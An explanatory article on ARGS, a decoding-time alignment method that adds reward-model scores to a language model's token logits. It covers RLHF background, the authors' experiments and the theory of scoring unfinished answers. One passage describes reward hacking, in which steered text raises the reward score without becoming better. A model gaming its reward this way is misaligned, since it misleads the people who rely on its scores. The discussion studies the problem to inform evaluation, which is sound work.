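# ARGS: alignment as reward-guided search at decoding time

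## How ARGS chooses each token

ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) steers a language model toward text that people prefer without changing the model's weights. At each generation step, a second model, trained on human preferences, scores the most likely next tokens. ARGS adds these scores to the language model's own and uses the combined scores to choose the next token.

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) proposed ARGS as an alternative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that many developers used at the time to fit language models to human preferences. They argued that PPO training is unstable and takes a lot of compute, and that a developer who changes the reward model, which stands in for human judgement, has to train the language model again. With ARGS, the developer can load the new reward model and continue generating text without retraining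 the language model.

### Tokens, logits and decoding

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that "learning" can be one token but is more often two, "learn" and "-ing". A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary for Llama 3, a model family from Meta, has about 128,000 entries.

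Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(\text{logit}(v))}{\sum_u \exp(\text{logit}(u))}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is higher than another's by $d$ is $e^d$ times as likely.

Decoding turns these scores into text. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$. The lower the temperature, the more often sampling picks the most likely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens.

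### Reward models and RLHF

A model that has only been pretrained continues text plausibly, which is often not what a user wants. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then goes on to internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

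Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known remedy. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give higher-rated answers.

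The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Lambert describes the standard design, a language model with a small linear layer on top that converts the model's internal state at the last token into a score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. To learn from such pairs, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on the gap between the two rewards:

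$$P(\text{preferred beats rejected}) = \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31, compared with 27% and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

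Equation 1 in Khanov and colleagues' paper, the loss for the reward model, lacks a minus sign. Minimising the loss as printed would lower the rewards of preferred answers. This looks like a misprint, because the reward model they trained ranked held-out pairs correctly far more often than chance. Zeng and colleagues print the loss with the minus sign, and Lambert's code also includes it.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change it. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), for example, shifted the rewards by a constant so that answers written by its human labelers averaged zero. The constant doesn't affect which token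 ARGS chooses, because ARGS only compares continuations of the same text.

The reinforcement-learning step of RLHF trains the model to earn high reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference copy of the model. PPO samples answers from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the weights in small steps, clipping any update that would move the model too far at once. It also needs a critic, an additional model that estimates the expected reward at each token. Zeng and colleagues point out that training the critic takes extra memory. This objection is somewhat weaker now because newer algorithms such as RLOO and GRPO need no critic and instead compare each sampled answer with others for the same prompt. They still need another training run when the reward model changes.

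Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reinforcement learning altogether. It starts from a formula for the ideal outcome of RLHF, in which the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible to compute. Solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss makes $Z(x)$ cancel. Developers can then minimise the loss directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO still changes the weights, so new preferences also require new training.

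### The algorithm

ARGS uses the reward model from RLHF during decoding instead of during training. In this section, the base model is the language model being steered, and the prefix is the unfinished answer up to a given token. Each step of ARGS works as follows.

1. The base model computes logits for the next token from the prompt and the prefix.
2. ARGS keeps the k tokens with the highest logits and discards the rest.
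3. It appends each of the k tokens in turn to the text, which gives k texts, each one token longer than before. The reward model scores every one of them.
4. For each candidate token $v$ it computes a combined score, where $x$ is the text so far and $w$ is the weight on the reward:

$$s(v) = \text{logit}(v) + w \cdot r([x, v])$$

5. It chooses one candidate, appends it for good, and returns to the first step.

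Scoring only the top k candidates keeps the computation manageable, since scoring all of Llama 3's vocabulary would take about 128,000 reward calculations per token. It also protects fluency, because the reward can only reorder tokens that the base model already rates as plausible. *SyRuP* (2026), a newer decoding method for making models follow system prompts, restricts itself to the top k for both reasons.

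For the choice in step 5 Khanov and colleagues give two variants. ARGS-greedy takes the candidate with the highest combined score, where $V^{(k)}$ is the set of k candidates:

$$v_{\text{selected}} = \underset{v \in V^{(k)}}{\arg\max}\; s(v)$$

ARGS-stochastic draws a candidate at random with probability

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(s(v)/\tau)}{\sum_{u \in V^{(k)}} \exp(s(u)/\tau)}$$

When $w$ is zero, the greedy variant becomes ordinary greedy decoding and the stochastic variant becomes top-k sampling. In both variants, adding a constant to all the rewards changes every candidate's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice of token.

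The weight $w$ sets how much a higher reward can make up for a lower likelihood. In the greedy variant, a token that trails the most likely token by $d$ logits scores higher overall if its reward is higher by more than $d/w$. Khanov and colleagues used $w = 1.5$ for their main model after tuning on validation data. At that weight, a one-point lead in reward makes up for a token being about 4.5 times less likely ($e^{1.5}$).

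The ARGS paper is a little vague about which base-model score enters the sum, calling it only the model's "assigned output" for the token. The choice matters because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so rewards that differ by whole points would outweigh them. The released code adds the reward to raw logits, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) also uses raw logits in its description of ARGS-greedy. Log-probabilities would work equally well, because they differ from logits by a constant that all candidates share.

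The stochastic rule has a close relation to the RLHF formula above. At temperature 1 the probability of a token is proportional to

$$P_{\text{base}}(v)\cdot \exp(w \cdot r([x,v]))$$

This has the same form as the ideal RLHF model, with $w$ in place of $1/\beta$. The sum that normalizes the probabilities is easy to compute here because it runs over k tokens rather than every possible answer. But the RLHF formula uses the reward of a complete answer, while ARGS uses the reward of a prefix, which may be very different. A later section discusses this problem.

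Methods for steering a model token by token with a second signal existed before 2024. Khanov and colleagues cite several of them, and see their own contribution as connecting such decoding to alignment by using the kind of reward model used in RLHF. Deng and Raffel independently built a decoder around a reward model at about the same time, but trained theirs with a squared-error loss instead of on pairwise rankings. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, groups ARGS with controlled decoding, another method that scores partial answers, and calls the approach an "inference-time analogue to traditional RLHF".

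### A worked example

Khanov and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "Hacking a bank account". The base model gives its three highest scores to "requires", "is" and "can". "Money" comes fourth with 0.07, which puts it outside the top k (here k is 3), so ARGS sets its combined score to minus infinity and it cannot be chosen. The base model's scores add up to more than 1, so they cannot be probabilities. Khanov and colleagues do not state the weight $w$ for this example, but their totals imply $w = 2$. For "requires", the total is $0.75 + 2 \times 0.32 = 1.39$.

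The last two columns below apply the stochastic formula at temperature 0.7, the value the authors used in their tests, first without the reward and then with it.

| Token | Logit | Reward | Combined score, w = 2 | Probability, w = 0 | Probability, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| requires | 0.75 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| is | 0.63 | 0.78 | 2.19 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| can | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.59 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

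Plain greedy decoding picks "requires", and the sentence goes on to describe obtaining access to the victim's account or details. ARGS-greedy picks "is", and the sentence becomes a statement that hacking a bank account is illegal and unethical. Changing this one token changes the rest of the answer because the base model continues from it.

Any $w$ above about 0.26 is enough to put "is" ahead of "requires", because its logit is only 0.12 lower and its reward is 0.46 higher. The stochastic variant is less reliable on this prompt. Even at $w = 2$, it would choose "requires" about 18 times in 100.

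The illustration is a favourable case because the base model scores the candidates almost equally and the reward model scores the harmless one well above the others after a single extra word. If the base model's logit for "requires" had been five higher than its logit for "is", the same rewards would not have changed the choice at $w = 2$. If no harmless continuation had been among the top k, ARGS could not have chosen one.

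### What has to be in place

ARGS requires access to the base model's logits at every step and control over which token comes next. Developers have both when they run an open-weight model themselves, but ARGS cannot be used through a service that returns only finished text.

ARGS also needs a trained reward model. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* lists this as a drawback of reward-guided decoding in general, and RLHF shares it, since its second step is to train a reward model. A developer without a suitable reward model must first collect preference pairs, or find a public set, and train one on them.

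The two models may differ in size and architecture, but they must share a tokenizer. The team's code, released on GitHub as deeplearning-wisc's *Alignment as Reward-Guided Search*, passes the base model's token numbers to the reward model without converting them back into text, so each number must stand for the same piece of text in both vocabularies. Many pairings of a base model from one family with a reward model from another therefore need an added conversion step.

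ARGS avoids retraining in the sense that nobody runs reinforcement learning on the base model, and the developer can change the reward model without training the base model again. However, the base model in the main tests had already learned from examples of good answers. Khanov and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it for one pass over the preferred answers in their preference dataset. They then trained the reward model, starting from that fine-tuned model. They also ran ARGS on the model without fine-tuning, and the next section gives those results.

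### The released code

The code follows the algorithm closely, with a few departures that matter to anyone who wants to run it.

The program in deeplearning-wisc's repository generates exactly as many tokens as the user requests, 128 by default, and never checks whether the base model has produced the token that marks the end of a text. If an answer is complete after 40 tokens, the model keeps going and may well begin an imaginary next question from the user. The evaluation scripts later cut the text where a new human turn begins. However, the script that measures reward makes this cut only for HH-RLHF, one of the paper's two datasets, and scores the outputs for the other, Stanford Human Preferences, at full length. A developer using the program would want to add a stopping check, if only to save the time spent generating text that nobody will read.

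Some settings are also easy to get wrong. The generation function defaults to $w = 0$ and $k = 1$, which is plain greedy decoding, so a user who sets neither gets no reward guidance. The stochastic variant is called "topk". The script that generates answers in bulk requires a temperature in its configuration file but does not pass it on, so sampling always runs at 0.7. The instructions call a faster greedy mode, which scores the candidates in batches, "greedy-large", but the code accepts only "greedy_large" and stops with an error on the other spelling.

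## What the authors' experiments show

Khanov and colleagues ran their main test on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic of conversations with an AI assistant. It has 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. Each contains a prompt and two answers, with a label for the one that crowd workers found more helpful and harmless. They used this dataset both to fine-tune the base model, LLaMA-7B, and to train the reward model. Even when given both complete answers, the reward model agreed with the crowd workers on only 74.58% of validation pairs.

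The authors ran ARGS with $w = 1.5$ and $k = 10$, and limited all answers to 128 tokens. They compared it with four ordinary decoding methods. Two of these, greedy decoding and top-k sampling, appeared in the previous section. Top-k sampling here drew from 40 tokens at temperature 0.7. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a given total, here 95%. Contrastive search picks from a few likely tokens, here eight, and penalises those that resemble the text so far.

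### Reward, diversity and coherence

The authors scored the answers on three metrics. Average reward is the mean score that the reward model gives the finished answers. Diversity measures how little an answer repeats itself. It multiplies the shares of distinct phrases of two, three and four words:

$$\text{diversity}(y) = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{unique } n\text{-word phrases in } y}{\text{all } n\text{-word phrases in } y}$$

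Coherence measures whether the answer stays on the subject of the prompt. A model called SimCSE turns the prompt and the answer into vectors, and coherence is the cosine of the angle between them. A false answer can score well if it is on topic.

| Decoding method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.732 | 0.619 | 0.544 |
| ARGS-greedy | 6.872 | 0.670 | 0.526 |
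| Top-k sampling | 5.476 | 0.783 | 0.551 |
| ARGS-stochastic | 6.558 | 0.772 | 0.525 |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.117 | 0.813 | 0.542 |
| Contrastive search | 5.245 | 0.824 | 0.470 |

Both variants of ARGS score clearly higher on reward than any of the ordinary methods. ARGS-greedy scores 1.14 points higher than greedy decoding but is slightly less coherent. ARGS-stochastic scores 1.08 points higher than top-k sampling, its natural counterpart, with almost the same diversity and slightly lower coherence.

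ARGS-greedy is more diverse than greedy decoding but less diverse than the other three baselines. Its lead over greedy decoding may be partly due to its longer answers. The script in deeplearning-wisc's repository adds one to the total number of phrases in each fraction, which lowers the scores of short answers most. An answer of $N$ words and punctuation marks that never repeats a phrase scores $(N-3)/N$. One greedy answer in the paper, "What kind of work would you like to do?", scores 0.7, while an answer without repetition and with $N = 100$ would score 0.97.

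Khanov and colleagues also tested the methods on LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning. The average reward was 3.981 with greedy decoding and 5.026 with ARGS-greedy, which this time improved both diversity (from 0.567 to 0.611) and coherence (from 0.426 to 0.456). But the reward was still lower than the 5.732 for greedy decoding on the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on good answers raised the reward by 1.75 points, while ARGS alone raised it by 1.05. A developer who can run one pass of fine-tuning should probably do that first and add ARGS afterwards.

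### The effect of w and k

As the authors raised the weight $w$, average reward rose and then fell. Coherence stayed close to the greedy baseline at weights of 0.5 and 1 but dropped when the weight was too large. Since the authors tuned $w$ for average reward alone, a developer who cares more about coherence may want a value below the 1.5 they chose.

The fall in reward at high $w$ is surprising, since a higher weight gives the reward model more influence over every token. The authors suspect that a high weight favours short-term rewards, so it can select tokens that score well in an unfinished answer but lead to a worse finished one.

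The number of candidates mattered much less, and results for $k = 40$ differed only slightly from those for $k = 10$. This is expected given the scoring rule. A token 100 times less likely than the top token trails it by 4.6 logits, so at $w = 1.5$ it needs a reward about 3 points higher to catch up. Few tokens outside the top ten are likely to have so large a reward advantage, since the candidates differ by only one word.

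### How to read the gain in reward

The paper's abstract puts the gain over greedy decoding at 19.56%, the averages in the table above give 19.9%, and the appendix gives 18%. These differences are small, and a bigger problem is that the rewards have an arbitrary zero point, as the previous section explained, so a percentage gain means very little. If every reward were 10 higher, the averages would be 15.732 and 16.872, and the same gain of 1.14 points would be 7.2%.

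The results without fine-tuning show the same problem. ARGS-greedy gained fewer points there than on the fine-tuned model (1.05 against 1.14), but its percentage gain was larger (26%) because the baseline was lower. The percentage can even have the wrong sign. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reran ARGS on HH-RLHF with a Llama 3 model and a different reward model. The base model averaged −0.24 and ARGS averaged 1.87, so an improvement of 2.11 points becomes −879%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shifts each reward model's scores so that the starting model averages zero, which makes such percentages impossible to calculate.

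The gain in points is easier to interpret. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if one answer scores 1.14 points higher than another, people should prefer it about 76% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide to the whole test, since the gap varies from prompt to prompt.

The reward score on HH-RLHF comes from the same reward model that steered the text. ARGS favours tokens that this model scores highly, including those it overrates. Text can therefore earn a higher reward without being better, a problem known as reward hacking. The result on HH-RLHF shows that ARGS raises the reward score, but not how much better the answers are. One remedy is to steer with one reward model and grade with another, as Wang and colleagues did in a check on their own method.

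### GPT-4's verdicts

Khanov and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers to 300 random test prompts. The two answers were shown in random order, and GPT-4 scored each from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and level of detail. The authors cite earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time.

The authors report how often ARGS-greedy won or tied. The table also gives the remaining share, which ARGS lost, and its lead in average reward from the earlier test.

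| ARGS-greedy against | Won or tied | Lost | Lead in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 64.33% | 35.67% | 1.14 |
| Top-k sampling | 54.33% | 45.67% | 1.40 |
| Nucleus sampling | 55.33% | 44.67% | 1.76 |
| Contrastive search | 62.00% | 38.00% | 1.63 |

It is tempting to read anything above 50% as a victory, but a win-or-tie rate counts every tie in favour of ARGS. Suppose two methods are equally good and a share $t$ of comparisons are ties. Each method wins half of the rest, so its win-or-tie rate is

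$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = 50\% + \frac{t}{2}$$

On this measure, two equal methods both score 55% if one comparison in ten is a tie. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists its base model at 50.00, which is the right reference point only if there are no ties.

The ARGS paper does not report the number of ties. The deeplearning-wisc script counts equal scores as a tie. It also counts a tie when it cannot read a verdict, because it then records 0 for both answers.

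The results against top-k and nucleus sampling are weak evidence. ARGS would be level with top-k if about 9% of the comparisons were ties, and with nucleus sampling if about 11% were. Even with no ties, a sample of 300 prompts has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, so both results are compatible with no difference. The results against greedy decoding and contrastive search are stronger, because ties would have to make up 29% and 24% of the comparisons, respectively, for the methods to be equal. That many ties is possible when a judge gives marks out of ten.

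GPT-4's ranking of the baselines also seems to differ from the reward model's. Greedy decoding comes closest to ARGS in average reward, and nucleus sampling is furthest behind. In GPT-4's comparisons, however, ARGS did best against greedy decoding and much less well against nucleus sampling. The authors describe the GPT-4 results as consistent with the automatic metrics, but the two agree only in that both favour ARGS. The win-or-tie rate in the abstract comes from the comparison with greedy decoding, which is the most favourable to ARGS of the four.

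### What the answers look like

The authors print several pairs of answers, and the clearest improvement is in the answers to a user who wants to decorate a house with a musical Christmas light show. Greedy decoding produces an offer to help and a question about how many strings of lights the user wants to connect, then repeats that question until the answer reaches the length limit. ARGS-greedy produces advice to use LED or incandescent lights, power strips and timers, and to do a test run before adding more.

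Another user asks which materials to look for in a winter glove. Greedy decoding produces a request to explain what "winter glove" means. ARGS-greedy answers the question by recommending leather gloves, but seven sentences in a row begin "They are also", and the text describes the gloves as durable three times and as warm twice. It also calls them waterproof, which untreated leather is not. Similarly, five of the six sentences in an answer about teaching a child addition begin "I think the best way to".

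In five of the six printed pairs, greedy decoding ends by asking the user a question, while ARGS-greedy attempts an answer every time. The authors picked these examples, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that much of the gain comes from replacing unhelpful questions with longer, more direct answers. Average length would help test this, but the paper does not report it, even though the released evaluation script calculates it. Length could also influence GPT-4's judgments, since its instructions list level of detail among the qualities to reward.

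### The comparison with PPO and DPO

A separate experiment compared ARGS with training-based methods. It used small models from OPT, an older Meta family, and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of about 349,000 training examples built from Reddit posts. It also used a different reward model, so the rewards below cannot be compared with those from HH-RLHF.

Khanov and colleagues first tested ARGS on base models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, steered by reward models of 125 and 350 million. They scored all the answers to 1,000 test prompts with the larger reward model, and ARGS beat greedy decoding in every combination. The runs steered by the smaller reward model are the paper's best evidence that the gains in reward don't come only from using the same model to steer and score. That evidence is limited because both reward models were trained on the same dataset and may share the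 same mistakes.

They then compared ARGS-greedy, at $w = 2$ and $k = 10$, with PPO and DPO. All three started from the same fine-tuned OPT-1.3b, and ARGS and PPO used the 350-million-parameter reward model.

| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS-greedy | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

ARGS and PPO earn almost the same reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.10-point gap between them corresponds to a preference of about 52 to 48. GPT-4's judgments favored ARGS much more strongly, with ARGS winning or tying in 72.33% of comparisons with PPO. PPO's low coherence may explain the difference, because GPT-4 can mark down an off-topic answer that the reward model scores highly. The authors report no GPT-4 comparison with DPO.

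The result applies more to this PPO run than to PPO in general. The authors trained for one pass over the data with the default settings of DeepSpeed-Chat, a training toolkit from Microsoft. They describe no tuning of PPO for this task, though they did tune $w$ and $k$ for ARGS. DPO also had one pass, and its diversity of 0.096 suggests that something went wrong. If the three fractions in the diversity formula were equal, fewer than half of the phrases in a typical DPO answer would be distinct. Average reward is also a slightly unfair measure for DPO, which never trains against the reward model used for grading. The experiment shows that ARGS can match a basic PPO run on a small model without any reinforcement learning, but not how it would compare with well-tuned training.

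### Limits of the tests

The authors concede that they used only standard preference datasets and did not try harder tasks such as multi-step reasoning. They also observed that a better reward model leads to better text, so a developer with a weaker one may not get the same results. None of the experiments had people judge the answers.

The experiments omit the most important comparison, best-of-n sampling, in which the base model writes several complete answers and the reward model picks one. Like ARGS, this method needs a reward model but no reinforcement learning. None of the four baselines on HH-RLHF uses a reward model, so the main test shows that using one during decoding raises the reward. It doesn't show that scoring every token is the best way to use it.

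## Why scoring an unfinished answer can mislead

ARGS uses a full-sequence reward model, which is trained only on complete answers, but applies it almost entirely to prefixes. With k = 10, a 128-token answer takes 1,280 reward scores, and 1,270 of them are for unfinished texts. Xie and colleagues call this a "granularity mismatch". A useful score for a prefix would reflect how the answer is likely to turn out, and the RLHF formula defines exactly what that score should be.

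### The next-token rule behind RLHF

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, write the RLHF formula with a $\beta$ that multiplies the reward instead of dividing it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$$

Here the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, and a larger $\beta$ gives the reward more influence.

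The formula covers complete answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. To find the probability of a token $v$ after a prefix $p$, add up the probabilities of all complete answers that begin with $p$ and then $v$, and divide by the total for all complete answers that begin with $p$:

$$\pi^*(v \mid x, p) = \frac{\sum_{z} \pi^*(p\,v\,z \mid x)}{\sum_{z'} \pi^*(p\,z' \mid x)}$$

After substituting the RLHF formula, $Z(x)$ and the base model's probability of $p$ cancel, which leaves

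$$\pi^*(v \mid x,p) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x,p)\cdot\frac{M(p\,v)}{M(p)}, \qquad M(q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,q)}\big[\exp(\beta\, r(x, q\,z))\big]$$

$M(q)$ is the average of $\exp(\beta r)$ over all the ways the base model might finish the text $q$, weighted by how likely each one is. Since $M(p)$ is the same for every candidate, the rule multiplies each token's ordinary probability by $M(p\,v)$. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $\beta$ puts this average back on the scale of rewards:

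$$V(q) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln M(q)$$

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives the same expression for the value of a prompt, and notes that sampling several answers from the base model is enough to estimate it. This is practical once per prompt, but during decoding it would require generating several complete answers for each candidate token at every step. Calculating the value exactly is infeasible because the number of possible endings grows exponentially with their length. *Collab* (2025) describes the ideal token-level score as unavailable in practice, and treats both ARGS and controlled decoding as ways to approximate it.

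### What ARGS computes instead

ARGS puts $\exp(w \cdot r(x, p\,v))$ in the place of $M(p\,v)$. The effect on a whole answer of $T$ tokens follows from multiplying the token probabilities together. For the stochastic variant at temperature 1, ignoring the restriction to the top k, the result is

$$P_{\text{ARGS}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{\exp\!\big(w\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x, y_{1:t})\big)}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t(x, y_{<t})}$$

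where $y_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities at step $t$ add up to 1. In the RLHF formula, only the reward of the finished answer appears in the exponent, and a single constant $Z(x)$ serves every answer to the prompt. ARGS adds up the rewards of all $T$ prefixes and normalises separately at each step, by an amount that depends on the text so far. In general, the two distributions are therefore different.

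The separate normalisation turns out to be the root of the difference. Subtracting the score of the text so far from every candidate's reward changes none of the probabilities. After that subtraction, the rewards in the sum cancel in pairs, and the exponent contains only the reward of the finished answer minus a constant for the prompt. This matches RLHF with $w = \beta$, so any remaining difference comes from the normalising terms. They all equal 1 if every unfinished prefix satisfies

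$$r(x,p) = \frac{1}{w}\ln \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,p)}\big[\exp(w \cdot r(x, p\,v))\big]$$

ARGS would be exact if the reward model's score for a prefix equaled the exponential average of its scores one token later, but ordinary reward-model training does nothing to produce this property.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the base model finds two tokens, A and B, equally likely. If it writes A, the finished answer earns +2 or −2 with equal chance. If it writes B, the finished answer always earns 0.5. For A, the RLHF value is

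$$V(A) = \ln\frac{e^{2}+e^{-2}}{2} = \ln 3.76 = 1.33$$

For B it is 0.5. The table compares this rule with two plausible alternatives and shows the chance of choosing A when each score replaces the reward.

| Score given to the token | A | B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential average (RLHF) | 1.33 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Expected reward | 0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Best reachable reward | 2 | 0.5 | 82% |

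Expected reward favours B because it is calculated as if the base model will finish the answer without steering. RLHF steers the later tokens too, and after A it would reach the +2 ending 98% of the time, so the risk of −2 hardly matters. The best reachable reward does not include that risk at all.

RLHF's exponential average approaches the expected reward as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the best reachable reward as $\beta$ grows. In this example, RLHF favors B when $\beta$ is below about 0.26.

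ARGS has no entry in the table because its choice depends on the reward model's scores for the bare prefixes "A" and "B". The rewards of the finished answers do not determine those scores.

### Rashid and colleagues' theorem

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on full sequences with the Bradley-Terry loss may assign any value to a prefix. Their proof treats the reward of an answer as the sum of rewards for its tokens. Training determines the total, but many ways of dividing it among tokens fit the data equally well, and each gives different scores for the prefixes.

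In the extreme case, a reward model scores every unfinished answer zero and gives the whole reward at the last token. Such a model could rank complete answers perfectly, but ARGS would write exactly what the base model writes on its own until the last token, because all candidates would be tied at zero. By then, there is almost nothing left to change.

The theorem describes what training permits, which may differ from what trained networks do. To score every prefix at zero, a network would have to learn to tell finished texts from unfinished ones, and nothing in the training data requires that. The score probably shifts gradually as helpful or harmful phrases appear. If prefix scores were all zero or pure noise, ARGS could not have produced the gains that Khanov and colleagues measured. Rashid and colleagues' own tests also showed gains. When they used GPT2-large, a small model from OpenAI,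 to summarise Reddit posts, ARGS earned an average reward of 1.57, compared with −0.11 for top-k sampling.

It is less clear how good the prefix scores are. Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries and cut three quarters of the pairs to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. With ties removed, the full-sequence reward model matched the human choices on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, no better than chance. The evidence is thin because there were only about ten pairs at each length. People also find partial summaries hard to judge, so some of the disagreement may be noise in the human choices. In another of their tests, on English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 31.7 to 29.4, but this drop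 is smaller than the reported margins of about 3.5 points.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, found a more obvious failure on longer answers. They ran ARGS on the Tulu 2 models with prompts that call for answers longer than the 128 tokens in the original tests. At $w = 1.5$, the value from the ARGS paper, it produced gibberish. They lowered $w$ to 0.4, the largest value that avoided this, but answers still often broke down as they grew longer. They suspect that inaccurate prefix scores caused this. The scale of the new reward model's scores could be partly responsible, since the best $w$ for one reward model may not suit another.

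Researchers have proposed several replacements for the full-sequence reward model. The four below all use a model trained to score prefixes, so developers can't just load an ordinary reward model and start generating, as they can with ARGS.

### PARGS: training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling), keeps the ARGS decoding rule but changes the training data. From each pair of complete answers, they take pairs of equal-length prefixes and label the prefix of the preferred answer as preferred. They then apply the usual Bradley-Terry loss to these prefixes instead of to complete answers. Training on every prefix would take a lot of computation, so they use a random sample 1.5 to 2 times as large as the set of complete answers.

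The inherited labels are often wrong about the prefixes themselves. A bad answer may begin well, and two answers may share their first words, in which case the label gives no information about those words. The authors acknowledge that people would struggle to compare unfinished texts, and they interpret the labels as describing outcomes. They prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the gap between two prefix scores gives the probability that an answer beginning with the first prefix beats one beginning with the second. This removes the arbitrariness that full-sequence training leaves in prefix scores.

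PARGS still doesn't recover the RLHF rule, though. Rashid and colleagues show that it samples in proportion to a ratio of two different RLHF distributions, one over prefixes of length $i$ and one over prefixes of length $i-1$. They accept this so that the method runs in reasonable time. Their proof doesn't depend on how the reward model was trained, so the result also applies to stochastic ARGS, and the advantage of PARGS is in what its scores mean.

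Even accurate win probabilities can favour the wrong token. In a follow-up paper, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which the prefix that leads to the best answer has only a 1/3 probability of being preferred. This could happen if one of three answers beginning with A beats everything else and the other two lose to an answer beginning with B. The two-token example above has a milder version of this problem. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer beginning with A beats one beginning with B about 45% of the time, so PARGS would favour B, while RLHF favours A.

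### Controlled decoding: predicting the final reward

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a prefix scorer to predict the reward that an answer will earn on average if the base model finishes it:

$$V_{\text{CD}}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,q)}\big[r(x, q\,z)\big]$$

Decoding then samples each token with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x,p)\exp(\lambda V_{\text{CD}}(p\,v))$, where $\lambda$ plays the part of $w$.

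There are two ways to train the scorer. In CD-FUDGE, the base model generates complete answers, an ordinary reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict the final score from every prefix. CD-Q can learn from answers the base model didn't generate. Its target for an unfinished prefix is the average of its own predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and only finished answers receive a reward. Both methods first need a full-sequence reward model, so the prefix scorer requires additional training.

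Mudgal and colleagues prove that their sampling rule is optimal for an objective that balances expected reward against drift from the base model one token at a time. They note that this objective is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF. It corresponds to the "expected reward" row of the table, so it undervalues a token whose outcomes vary widely, even when later steering could secure a good outcome. For small $\beta$, it undervalues the token by roughly $\beta/2$ times the variance of the final reward. The follow-up paper by Rashid and colleagues gives a stronger counterexample, in which the token that leads to the best answer has a value of 0 and its rival has a value of 4. Those values would arise if the first token led to +10 or −10 with equal chance and the second always led to 4.

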